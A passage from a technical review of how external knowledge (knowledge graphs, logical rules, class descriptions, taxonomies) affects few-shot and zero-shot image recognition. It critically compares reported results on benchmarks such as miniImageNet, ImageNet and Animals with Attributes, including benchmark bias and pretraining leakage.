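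Peng and colleagues call their results especially encouraging with one or two examples. *SEGA* lists KTN at 64.4% on miniImageNet with one example and 74.2% with five. These scores are about a point below those of AM3 with a prototypical network, although KTN has a smaller image encoder. They don't show how much WordNet contributed.

*Knowledge Graph Transfer Network for Few-Shot Recognition* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence because it also reports tests of its network, KGTN, with uninformative graphs. KGTN links every pair of classes with a strength that depends on their similarity. In one version, the strength is 0.4 raised to the power d − d_min, where d is the distance between the word vectors of the two class names and d_min is the distance from the first class to its nearest neighbour. If the class nearest to zebra is at distance 5, its link to zebra has strength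 1, and classes at distances 6 and 8 have links of strength 0.4 and about 0.06.

Each class starts with a vector of random numbers. In every round, it receives the sum of the other classes' vectors, weighted by link strength, and a learned gate controls how much its own vector changes. After the last round, an output layer turns the vector into a row of classifier weights. Training uses the photographs of seen classes and the few examples of new ones, so those examples directly influence the new classes' weights.

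Chen and colleagues found that starting the seen classes from rows that an ordinary classifier had already learned lowered accuracy on new classes by up to 5 points with one example. They suggest that the graph network gets more training when it builds the seen rows from scratch.

The main test, ImageNet-FS, splits ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes into 389 seen and 611 new ones, and keeps 311 of the new classes for the final evaluation. An answer counts as correct if the right class is among the five highest-scoring classes. The baseline, SGM, uses the same image encoder and classification loss but no graph. The Wikidata row comes from *KGTN-ens* (Filipiak, Fensel and Filipowska, 2022), which built a graph from vectors trained on Wikidata, a large public collection of facts.

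| Graph | 1 example | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SGM) | 54.3 | 67.0 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| All links equal | 53.4 | 67.4 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| Random links | 54.4 | 67.4 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| Wikidata | 55.6 | 67.8 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| WordNet | 60.1 | 69.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Word vectors | 62.1 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 82.3 |

With random links, KGTN does about as well as SGM, so the extra network layers alone add almost nothing. This is a cleaner control than the one for GCNZ, where random edges also destroyed the information in the word vectors. Information about which classes are similar accounts for 7.7 points of KGTN's gain with one example, 3.5 with two, 0.6 with five and 0.4 with ten.

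The last of these differences could be due to chance. When Filipiak and colleagues ran KGTN five times with ten examples, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.40 points. If the version with random links varies as much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.25 points. When the test also includes images of seen classes, KGTN scores 68.3% and SGM 60.7% with one example, but with ten examples KGTN scores 83.5% and SGM 83.6%.

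IDeMe-Net performed practically the same as KGTN with WordNet, without using external knowledge. It makes extra training images by fusing pairs of photographs, and it scored 60.1% with one example and 69.6% with two.

On another benchmark, with all 1,000 standard classes as seen classes and 360 new ones, the gain lasted longer as examples were added. KGTN led SGM by 10.9 points with one example and by 3.9 with five. *Large Scale Few Shot Learning Knowledge Transfer With Class Hierarchy* (2019) groups classes by their names' word vectors and also predicts the groups. Its method was 3.5 points behind KGTN with one example but only 0.2 behind with five. The comparison is less exact because Chen and colleagues could not use the same training photographs as the earlier work.

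Wikidata did poorly even though it contains far more facts than WordNet. Filipiak and colleagues report gains of up to 3.44 points over uninformative graphs, but that figure compares their best method of scoring images with a control that uses a different method. When both use the same method, Wikidata beats random links by 1.2 points. The team suspects that low-quality vectors for Wikidata's entries are the cause.

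Combining graphs improved accuracy only a little further. Filipiak and colleagues ran one copy of the graph network for WordNet and another for word vectors, and took the higher score for each class. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points with one example and 0.1 with ten. Adding Wikidata as a third graph lowered one-example accuracy below that of word vectors alone.

### Newer descriptions and encoders

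All these accuracies are now out of date because both text and image encoders have improved. *Semantic Prompt for Few-Shot Image Recognition* (2023) reports one-example accuracy on miniImageNet 5.2 points above that of earlier text-based methods, including KTN and AM3. Most of those methods used older convolutional encoders, so the text cannot explain the whole difference. With five examples, one of the earlier methods was still better. CLIP's text encoder gave higher one-example accuracy than GloVe's word vectors, probably because CLIP learned from images as well as text.

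*KNN Transformer with Pyramid Prompts for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) improves on Semantic Prompt by another 4.4 points with one example and 3.0 with five. In the AM3 experiments on miniImageNet, most of the benefit of text disappeared with five examples. The KNN Transformer's gain shrinks much less, so it probably comes largely from better processing of the images.

By 2025, large multimodal models, which process both images and text, could write the descriptions. SynTrans, the system in *Connecting Giants* (2025), converts such descriptions and visual embeddings into classifier weights, then combines them with weights from the few examples. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on four benchmarks, even with a simple image encoder. However, the large models' training data probably included most of the benchmarks' "new" classes, so the gain may not come from the facts in the descriptions.

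### Logical rules when labels are scarce

Xu and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on logic with few labels, testing semantic loss with the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. With this rule, the loss is low whenever the model is confident in one class, even the wrong one, so computing it requires no label.

Xu and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each with ten classes. They kept a few labels, spread evenly across the classes, and used the remaining training images without labels.

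| Dataset | Labels | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.3 | 98.8 |
| MNIST | all | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | all | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 91.0 | 90.9 |

The gain of almost 20 points on MNIST is measured against the network in the third column, which ignores the unlabelled images. A fairer baseline is entropy regularisation, an older technique that also rewards confident answers on unlabelled images but involves no logic. With the same amount of tuning, it reached 96.3% with 100 labels and 98.3% with 1,000, so semantic loss improves on it by 2.1 and 0.5 points.

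Xu and colleagues made this comparison only on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST with 100 labels, semantic loss beat ladder networks, another method that learns from unlabelled images, by 5.3 points. The CIFAR-10 results come from a single run.

These experiments test learning from few labels, not recognising new classes. With 100 labels, every digit has ten labelled examples and thousands of unlabelled ones. The rule contains no facts about any digit, and a softmax already treats the classes as mutually exclusive. Semantic loss recognised no sixes in Li and colleagues' test with unlabelled sixes, which comes closer to testing a new class.

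Few studies seem to have tested logical constraints on new classes in the standard few-shot protocol. Chen and colleagues' survey counts logical rules as a form of knowledge graph, but AM3 uses class names or attributes, and KGTN reduces every graph to distances between classes. KGTN can therefore use the fact that zebras are ungulates only to strengthen the links between zebras and other ungulates, not to rule out "zebra" for a picture of a lion.

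Researchers could test this directly by training an "ungulate" detector on seen animals, then giving the model one photograph each of a zebra and a lion, both taken on the savanna. The rule "a zebra is an ungulate" could lower a test image's zebra score when the detector finds no ungulate, even if the background matches the zebra photograph. A matched baseline would receive the same detector output and the same fact, but as an extra number in each prototype instead of a rule.

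## Do models pretrained on images and text still gain from added knowledge?

Models such as CLIP still gain from added knowledge, but the gains are small and only partly due to its content. In 2023, class descriptions from a language model raised CLIP's average accuracy by about one point, as did random words and characters. In 2026 tests, class hierarchies made newer models' answers more consistent, but raised accuracy on individual species by only about one to three points.

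### How CLIP labels a photograph

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder map photographs and sentences into the same vector space. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) describes how the two encoders train together on web images and their captions. The loss has the same form as the loss from FLPN's class axiom, with captions in place of class prototypes. One term pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch, and a second term does the same for each caption with respect to the images.

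CLIP classifies a photograph by encoding a sentence such as "a photo of a zebra" for each candidate class and picking the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. These vectors serve as the classifier's weights, one row per class, so anyone can add a class by typing its name.

Researchers call this zero-shot because CLIP needs no labelled zebra photographs. But its pretraining images probably include many zebras with "zebra" in the caption, which works much like a label. For these models, "unseen" therefore means only that a class is missing from the labelled training set.

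### Accuracy depends on how common a concept is

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of ten CLIP models with how often concepts appeared in their pretraining data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and, for each one, counted the pretraining examples in which both the image and its caption contained it. The pretraining sets ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs.

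Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 10 points, the next 10 points require another 9,000 examples. The trend also held for a model whose pretraining set lacked the 50 million images most similar to the tests, and for models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

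More than two thirds of the concepts hardly ever occur in the pretraining data. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although larger models had a smaller gap. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a tropical kingbird is also hard to tell from other kingbirds.

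Changing how often concepts appear in pretraining gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a CLIP-style model pretrained with rare concepts sampled more often. It recognised those concepts better than a comparison model that had processed twice as many examples, and it performed almost as well on common ones. Some common classes still had low accuracy, so frequency isn't the only factor.

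Combinations matter too. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each pair an ImageNet object with something else, and measured how strongly the two words go together in captions:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair, and p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the separate words. A CLIP model's accuracy at recognising the ImageNet object was 14 points higher on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. There was a similar gap of 10 points when a small picture of an unrelated object was pasted onto a real photograph. So for CLIP-based methods such as LogicCAR, the difficulty of a new pair may depend partly on captions that were not counted as training labels.

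### Descriptors, definitions and subclasses

Researchers have added knowledge to these models in several ways. The best-known method, by Menon and Vondrick, asks the language model GPT-3 for visible features of each class. The prompt for a waffle becomes "waffle, which has a round shape", with a separate prompt for each feature. The class's score is the average similarity between the image and its n prompts:

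score = (1/n) Σ x · t_d = x · [ (1/n) Σ t_d ]

The right-hand side shows that the descriptors still produce one row of weights, the average of the prompt vectors. The method therefore cannot require a waffle to both be round and have a grid pattern, as a logical "and" would. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured an average gain of 1.2 points from these descriptors on eight datasets.

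K-LITE (2022) adds knowledge during pretraining by attaching definitions from WordNet and the online dictionary Wiktionary to words in the training text. It later does the same for the class names. A rare word such as "kulfi" then comes with more familiar ones such as "frozen" and "dessert". The K-LITE paper reports improvements in tests covering 20 image-classification datasets. The definitions also change what the encoders learn, so these gains do not necessarily come from a better prompt at test time.

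CHiLS, a 2023 method by Novack and colleagues, replaces broad class names with the names of their subclasses. Given a photograph of a husky, CLIP might score "wolf" at 0.25, "dog" at 0.24 and "husky" at 0.31. CHiLS picks the highest-scoring subclass, "husky", and returns its parent, "dog". The subclasses can come from an existing hierarchy or a language model. Novack and colleagues found that the method improved zero-shot accuracy, but it helps little when the classes are already single species.

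### Random words work as well as descriptors

Roth and colleagues suspected that the gain from GPT-3's descriptors came from averaging over several prompts. Many descriptors, such as "a sour and spicy smell", did not describe anything visible, and those for the food "Peking duck" included "webbed feet".

WaffleCLIP replaces the descriptors with random text. A prompt might read "a photo of a waffle, which has jmhj, !J#m". Each class gets 30 such prompts, half with random words and half with random characters, and the random text is about as long as the class names. The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. They cover ImageNet objects (two versions), birds, satellite images, places, food, pets and textures.

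| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3 |
| GPT-3 descriptors of the class | 58.6 |
| The same random selection of GPT-3 descriptors for every class | 58.2 |
| Random words and characters (WaffleCLIP) | 58.6 |
| A broad concept, such as "food" | 59.0 |
| Random text and a broad concept | 59.7 |
| Random text, GPT-3 descriptors and a broad concept | 60.2 |

(The 59.7 is recalculated from the separate datasets; the printed average is 59.5.)

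WaffleCLIP's result is an average over seven runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so it ties with the descriptors. The two were also close with other image encoders. With a larger transformer, random text reached 69.0% and descriptors 69.1%. With ResNet-50, random text reached 54.2% and descriptors 54.8%.

A plausible explanation is that any single sentence shifts the vector for "waffle" in an accidental direction. Averaging the vectors of many sentences cancels much of this shift and keeps what the sentences share, the class name. Adding random noise directly to CLIP's text vectors did not help, so the variation apparently has to pass through the text encoder.

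Another experiment scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average. Accuracy on eleven datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.0%. This suggests that the descriptors didn't supply useful facts, since one good match should help if they did.

The content of the descriptors has some effect. When Roth and colleagues gave each class another class's full list of descriptors, average accuracy on the eight datasets dropped to 55.0%, more than two points below plain CLIP. Descriptors also changed more of CLIP's predictions than random text did, correcting some errors and introducing others. On a dataset of car models, descriptors lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, perhaps because several BMW models received nearly the same description.

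Adding a broad concept to the prompt is meant to resolve ambiguous names. A "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete, so the prompt for pets becomes "a photo of a breed: a boxer". GPT-3 proposed a usable concept for five of the eight datasets. The average rose by 1.6 points, but 1.0 of those came from satellite images, which gained 8.1 points from "land use".

Roth and colleagues also tried the concepts on the wrong datasets. Calling satellite images "food" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 47.8%, almost as much as the correct concept, which raised it to 48.9%. For birds, "land use" did slightly better than "bird". The clearest evidence that meaning matters comes from the pet images, where "breed" raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.7% and every wrong concept lowered it. The food images also did best with their own concept.

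### Can better descriptors beat random text?

FuDD, a 2024 method by Esfandiarpoor and Bach, asks a language model for descriptions that separate classes CLIP might confuse. The shape of the bill, for example, may help tell a parrot from a sparrow, while "has feathers" is useless because it applies to both.

*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) compares FuDD with its own method, which selects descriptors using labelled photographs. The method takes CLIP's three most likely classes for an image and, for each class, keeps the descriptors that match that class's training photographs better than the other two classes' photographs.

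The averages below, again with CLIP ViT-B/32, are calculated from the separate accuracies on seven datasets. These include the bird dataset CUB, which also has its own column.

| Method | Most prompts per class | Uses labelled photographs | Average | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1 | no | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| GPT-3 descriptors | 12 | no | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| WaffleCLIP | 30 | no | 52.3 | 52.4 |
| FuDD | 1,842 | no | 53.6 | 54.3 |
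| Selected descriptors | 20 | yes | 56.2 | 56.3 |

FuDD beats WaffleCLIP on all seven datasets, by 1.3 points on average. It uses far more prompts, but WaffleCLIP's accuracy hardly improves beyond about 30 prompts, so averaging over more of them probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Most of the selected descriptors' lead over FuDD comes from satellite images, where accuracy is very unstable, at 58.6% with 20 descriptors and 44.5% with 50.

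Ma and colleagues also ran a test that removes most of the averaging effect. The class name appears in only one prompt, and the descriptors stand alone, as in "crispy brown crust" for apple pie. GPT-3's original descriptors added 0.6 points to CLIP's average, while selected descriptors, at most five per class, added 3.4. Applying the same selection to a pool of random descriptions added 1.1 points, so about a third of the gain did not require meaningful text. On flowers, the random pool reached 66.1% and the real descriptors 66.4%.

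The remaining 2.3 points are good evidence that CLIP can use the meaning of a well-chosen description. However, choosing the descriptions relies on labelled photographs of every class, so this is few-shot learning. A matched baseline would use the same photographs without any descriptions. Ma and colleagues also chose the class-name weight that gave the best accuracy on each dataset, which may inflate all the results somewhat.

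Newer models have since made these differences look small. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 70.5% on CUB with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o4-mini, compared with 54.2% for LaBo, which trains a classifier on top of CLIP using language-model descriptions. But on food, two descriptor methods built on CLIP scored about 93%, compared with 91.1% for the newer models.

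### Do newer models respect a class hierarchy?

A model that labels a photograph "anemone fish" should also label it "vertebrate". Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, tested this with about a million four-option questions, covering every level of the taxonomy for each photograph. The table shows how often models chose the right species and how often they got every level right for the same photograph. The animal taxonomy has six levels and the bird taxonomy has four.

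| Model | Animals, species | Animals, all levels | Birds, species | Birds, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 23.5 | 1.0 | 80.4 | 4.3 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 95.9 | 41.8 | 92.9 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2 | 35.7 | 75.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.7 | 32.4 | 67.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 63.8 | 43.0 | 87.3 | 82.0 |

OpenCLIP is a public version of CLIP, and BioCLIP 2 is a specialist model trained on biological classifications. The Qwen models and GPT-4o are large multimodal models. The test is especially hard for CLIP-style models because its wrong options are the ones that SigLIP, a model of this type, rated most plausible. SigLIP scored 12.7% on animal species, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

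GPT-4o got at least one broader group wrong for a third of the animals whose species it identified correctly. Looking up the chosen species' groups in a table could correct all of these errors. This would raise the share of animals with every level correct from 43.0% to 63.8%, but species accuracy would stay the same.

GPT-4o does not seem to lack taxonomic knowledge. When Tan and colleagues replaced the photographs with species names, it answered correctly at every taxonomic level for 96.9% of the animals, compared with 52.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Adding the complete bird hierarchy to the prompt did not solve the problem. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

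Training on the hierarchy helped more. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about plants, which raised its species accuracy on plants from 41.6% to 47.7% and the share with all levels correct from 17.7% to 29.3%. But species accuracy on animals also rose, by 3.7 points. Plant taxonomy contains no facts about animals, so some of the improvement must come from something else, such as practice with the question format or fine visual details.

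### Adding the hierarchy as a loss

*Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) comes close to a matched comparison, because its baseline and its method, HiR², receive the same facts. The baseline trains on the correct answer at each level of the hierarchy, and HiR² adds losses that make the model's internal vectors follow that hierarchy.

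HiR² computes one vector from the image for each level, such as "plant" and "flower". The flower vector should lie inside a cone that starts at the plant vector, which is a geometric version of "every flower is a plant". The loss is

max(0, angle − ω)

where the angle measures how far the flower vector lies from the cone's axis and ω is half the cone's width. The vectors lie in hyperbolic space, which expands quickly away from its centre and so has room for a tree's many branches. With the curvature set to −1, ω is arcsin(0.2/r), where r is the length of the spatial part of the parent's vector. At r = 0.4 this is 30°, so a flower vector 40° from the axis incurs a loss of 10°. At r = 0.8 the cone narrows to about 14.5°, which suits more specific groups. Another loss pushes classes with the same parent apart.

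He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one photograph for each of half the species and tested it on the other half. The share of these new species with every level correct rose from 15.7% to 17.6% for animals and from 10.9% to 13.1% for plants. With a different fine-tuning method, the gains were 0.5 and 3.6 points. On animals that were part of the fine-tuning, species accuracy was 39.0% originally, 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.4% with HiR². (Two column headings in that comparison seem to be wrong, but the figures match the paper's other results.)

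The gain was much larger on new bird species, where the share of answers correct at all levels rose from 8.8% to 32.8%. But the baseline looks unusually weak, since the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.8% on birds without any fine-tuning in tests by Tan and colleagues. HiR² may therefore have mostly prevented damage from the fine-tuning. A score for the original 3B model would help show whether it did.

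*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) presents TARA, a method from the same team that takes its knowledge from BioCLIP 2, a specialist model. TARA trains a Qwen model to produce internal vectors similar to BioCLIP 2's. Adding TARA to the same reinforcement learning raised species accuracy on plants and animals by 0.7 to 2.9 points. BioCLIP 2 supplies learned visual features as well as taxonomy, so these gains cannot be attributed to the taxonomy alone.

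TARA's hardest test uses insects from Central and South America, many of them probably new to science. The F1 score for naming a new insect's order rose from 23.3 to 33.5, but for naming its family it rose only from 11.5 to 12.7. F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of insects found. Even these gains are uncertain, because the paper reports identical baseline scores for familiar and new insects, which is unlikely for two different sets of photographs.

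### Rare and specialist classes

Species names remain difficult for many models. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (November 2026) tested 18 models on the same images at several taxonomic levels. On average, they identified the phylum correctly 72.5% of the time, the family 38.2% and the scientific name 12.3%. A hierarchy can narrow the choice to the species in one family, but this only helps when the model has identified the right family.

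Poor photographs also cause errors that a taxonomy can't correct. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) compared small Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 models with the original BioCLIP on 96 species. All of them did worse on images from automatic wildlife cameras than on clear photographs, by 9.6 to 26.6 points. When the Qwen3-VL and Gemma3 models could answer freely, 5.9% to 9.6% of their responses were plausible names of species that do not exist. Checking responses against a taxonomy would catch the invented names but would not identify the animal.

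*FieldGuideRAG* (2026) stores a photograph at every node of a knowledge graph, and a vision-language model compares the new image with the photograph of each candidate, without further training. This could help with species whose names rarely appear in captions. But a class with a stored photograph is no longer unseen, so a fair test of the graph would need a baseline with the same photographs and no graph.

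## Do the benchmarks measure transfer to new classes or closeness to the training classes?

ImageNet's standard tests largely measure closeness to the training classes. A method that only looks up the nearest seen class in WordNet scores 20.3% on the two-step classes, slightly more than the graph network GCNZ. On a test designed to prevent this shortcut, graph networks lose nearly all of their lead over word vectors. In the attribute datasets, many of the "unseen" animals were in the images used to pretrain the image encoder.

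### Correct answers that count as errors

Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, examined the positions of ImageNet's test classes in the WordNet hierarchy. Despite its name, the two-step set contains only direct parents or children of seen classes. It also contains pairs of unseen classes where one includes the other, such as "raptor" and "cathartid", a family of vultures.

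A model that labels a cathartid "raptor" is right, but the benchmark counts an error. If it labels an image from the "raptor" class "cathartid", it may be right or wrong, depending on which bird the image shows. A graph network that Hascoet and colleagues tested gave the exact label for 21.8% of images, a parent class for another 6.0% and a child class for 12.6%. Its real accuracy is therefore between 27.8% and 40.4%.

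The gap between scored and real accuracy is larger when seen classes are also permitted answers. A linear method with word vectors scored 1.9%, but it chose a parent or child of the labelled class for another 39.2% of images, so its real accuracy is between 16.0% and 41.1%. The graph network scored 10.3%, with an upper limit of 44.5%. Its lead over the linear method is 8.4 points on exact labels but 3.4 points at the upper limits, so part of the lead may come from choosing the same level of detail as the labels. Without the seen classes, the lead instead grows from 7.1 points on exact labels to 15.5 at the upper limits.

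### Solving the test without a description

Suppose the seen classes are horse and TV monitor, and the unseen classes are zebra and laptop. An ordinary classifier will label most zebras "horse" and most laptops "TV monitor". Renaming these two outputs "zebra" and "laptop" therefore classifies most of the images correctly, even though the classifier has no information about stripes. Hascoet and colleagues call this property of a benchmark "structural bias".

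They tried the same method on ImageNet. Each unseen class gets the vector of the seen class nearest to it in WordNet by shortest path, plus a little random noise to separate unseen classes matched to the same seen class. The seen classes' vectors are arbitrary codes that carry no information about which classes look alike. The model can only guess between unseen classes that share a match, and there must be many of these, since the two-step set has 1,589 unseen classes and there are only 1,000 seen classes to match them to.

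| Method | Class information | Two-step | Three-step | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynC | word vectors | 9.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| EXEM | word vectors | 12.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Nearest seen class | WordNet distance | 20.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| GCNZ | word vectors, WordNet | 19.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| DGP | word vectors, WordNet | 26.6 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

These methods use different image encoders, but Hascoet and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they implemented the trick with their own linear method. That method scored 14.7% on the two-step classes with word vectors, and replacing the word vectors with the nearest seen class added 5.6 points.

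To measure structural bias, they divide each unseen class's distance to the nearest seen class by its distance to the nearest other unseen class:

r(c) = (distance from c to the nearest seen class) / (distance from c to the nearest other unseen class)

In the example, zebra is two steps from horse and four from laptop, so r = 0.5. The average for ImageNet's two-step set is 0.55. Hascoet and colleagues drew test sets of 100 classes with different average ratios. At low ratios, the trick did about as well as the graph network. At the highest ratios, the trick fell almost to chance, and the graph network fell to roughly the level of the linear method. The graph network and the linear method both stayed well above chance, so word vectors support some real transfer. But the ratio also rises when unseen classes are close to one another, which makes them harder for any method to tell apart.

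### What does this mean for methods that use WordNet?

GCNZ and DGP receive the same hierarchy that determines which classes are in the test. Every two-step class has an edge to a seen class, and the network can pass information from the seen class along that edge. Using the hierarchy is fair, because a person who adds "conservatory" to a classifier may well know that it is a kind of greenhouse. But a high score is weak evidence that the network can combine known features into something new.

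Wang and colleagues checked whether GCNZ merely copies the weights of nearby seen classes. They compared each predicted row of weights with the rows of seen classes up to three steps away in the NELL graph and found them quite different. However, this check did not cover the WordNet graph, and two different rows can still give high scores to the same photographs.

The ImageNet subsets in the benchmark by Geng and colleagues have a similar design, since their unseen classes are one step from seen ones in a hierarchy that is part of the supplied knowledge. But each seen class has several unseen neighbours, which limits how accurate a model can be by pairing each seen class with one unseen class. With 28 seen and 52 unseen animals, pairing can reach at most 28/52, or 54%, and with 10 seen and 25 unseen objects, at most 40%. OntoZSL's best accuracies on these subsets, 38.6% and 33.2%, are below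 those limits, so they don't rule out pairing as an explanation.

Hascoet and colleagues built a replacement test of 500 ImageNet classes, chosen to make the structural ratio as high as possible without including any class that is a parent or child of another test class or of a seen class. They also removed classes with rare or ambiguous names ("cairn" can mean a heap of stones or a dog) and kept only photographs that a supervised classifier could label.

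| Method | Standard two-step test | New test | New test, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest seen class | 20.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| DeViSE, word vectors | 5.3 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| ESZSL, word vectors | 6.4 | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| GCNZ | 19.8 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DGP | 26.6 | 14.1 | 4.9 |

DGP's lead over ESZSL, the linear method, shrinks from 20.2 points to 0.6. Hascoet and colleagues got 14.7% with ESZSL, which would make the original lead about 12 points, but the drop is still large. When seen classes are also allowed as answers, DeViSE, which uses no graph, does best.

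Structural bias may not explain the whole change. Cleaning up the names probably helps word-vector methods more than graph networks, which can rely on WordNet when a name is rare. Across test sets, the correlation between accuracy and the frequency of the class names was 0.89 for the linear method and 0.74 for the graph network.

### How far does the knowledge reach?

DGP's accuracy falls from 26.6% on the two-step classes to 3.0% on the full set. Distance from the training classes is only one possible reason, because each larger set includes the smaller ones and the number of permitted answers grows from about 1,500 to 21,000. Compared with random guessing, DGP improves as the sets grow, from about 410 times as accurate to 500 and then 630.

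Comparing methods is more useful, since they all choose from the same list of answers on each test set. GCNZ leads EXEM on the two-step classes but not on the full set, while DGP's accuracy is 2.1 times EXEM's on the two-step classes and 1.7 times on the full set. A graph therefore helps most on classes near the seen ones, although DGP keeps a clear lead further out.

Accuracy depends on which unseen classes are tested as well as how many. Xian and colleagues found that SynC scored 15.8% on the 500 unseen ImageNet classes with the most photographs and 5.8% on the 500 with the fewest.

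A better way to study distance is to keep the test classes fixed and change the training classes. In *Large-Scale Zero-Shot Image Classification from Rich and Diverse Textual Descriptions*, Bujwid and Sullivan (2021) removed every animal from the seen classes in one version and the same number of random non-animals in another. Accuracy on unseen animals dropped sharply only when the animals were removed, whether the class descriptions were names or whole Wikipedia articles. They ran each version once, but the effect was much larger than their usual variation between runs.

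Close duplicates mattered less. With Wikipedia articles, accuracy on 500 unseen classes was 22.3%. It fell to 20.8% without the classes that had exactly the same articles as a seen class, such as "mountain tent" when "backpacking tent" was in training, or that shared a name with one. The advantage of articles over class names fell from 5.9 points to 5.1. Better descriptions therefore seem to help even when the training set has no near-copies of the unseen classes, as long as it has broadly similar ones.

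Jiao, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2021), in *What Remains of Visual Semantic Embeddings*, went further by taking the seen and unseen classes from different branches of WordNet. The models had to choose among all 448 seen and 160 unseen classes. A plain embedding based on DeViSE labelled 1.59% of the unseen images correctly, and a graph network 0.83%. A linear classifier trained with labels for all the classes got 79.1% of the unseen classes' images right, so the image features were good enough for the task. However, the scores were not calibrated, so bias towards the seen classes probably explains much of the failure. Measuring accuracy with only the unseen classes as possible answers would separate this bias from a failure to transfer.

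### Unseen classes in the pretraining data

If an image encoder was pretrained on images labeled "leopard", then leopard is not really an unseen class. Xian and colleagues found that six of the ten unseen animals in the old split of Animals with Attributes were among ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. They chose new unseen classes to avoid this overlap. The table gives the average accuracy of their 13 methods on each split, calculated from the methods' individual results.

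| Dataset | Old unseen classes in ImageNet's 1,000 | Old split | Corrected split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA1 | 6 of 10 | 69.8 | 53.3 |
| AWA2 | 6 of 10 | 69.3 | 53.0 |
| aPascal/aYahoo | 7 of 12 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

Average accuracy on the animals fell by more than 16 points. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the new split also tests different animals, which may be harder to recognise. On aPascal/aYahoo, more than half of the old unseen classes had leaked, yet average accuracy did not fall. Still, Xian and colleagues report that every method did better on the overlapping classes than on the rest.

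The correction also changed the ranking of methods, so a comparison on the old split could have favoured the wrong one. On AWA2, SAE had the highest accuracy on the old split, 80.7%, but dropped to 54.1% on the corrected split. SSE fell only from 67.5% to 61.0% and overtook it.

Newer encoders can bring back the overlap between pretraining classes and unseen classes. *Progressive Semantic-Visual Mutual Adaption for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) rejects encoders pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k because some of its classes are unseen classes in the corrected splits. Overlap doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Two methods that the paper marks as using ImageNet-21k reach U = 51.9 and 53.7 on AWA2, while the paper's own network, pretrained on the 1,000 standard classes, reaches 73.6. According to *Fine-Grained Zero-Shot Learning with Attribute-Centric Representations* (2025),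 pretraining on the 1,000-class set is now standard practice for zero-shot methods that use vision transformers.

Even then, close relatives remain. *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (2020) points out that the 1,000 classes include most of AWA2's animals and 59 classes related to birds. In its experiments, pretraining on 100 classes (100,000 images) instead of all 1,000 classes lowered the best accuracy from 18.3% to 15.7% on CUB and from 34.9% to 33.3% on AWA2. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) proposes training the encoder from scratch on the seen classes. Jiao and colleagues instead pretrained their encoder without labels, so its training still included pictures of the unseen classes but not their names.

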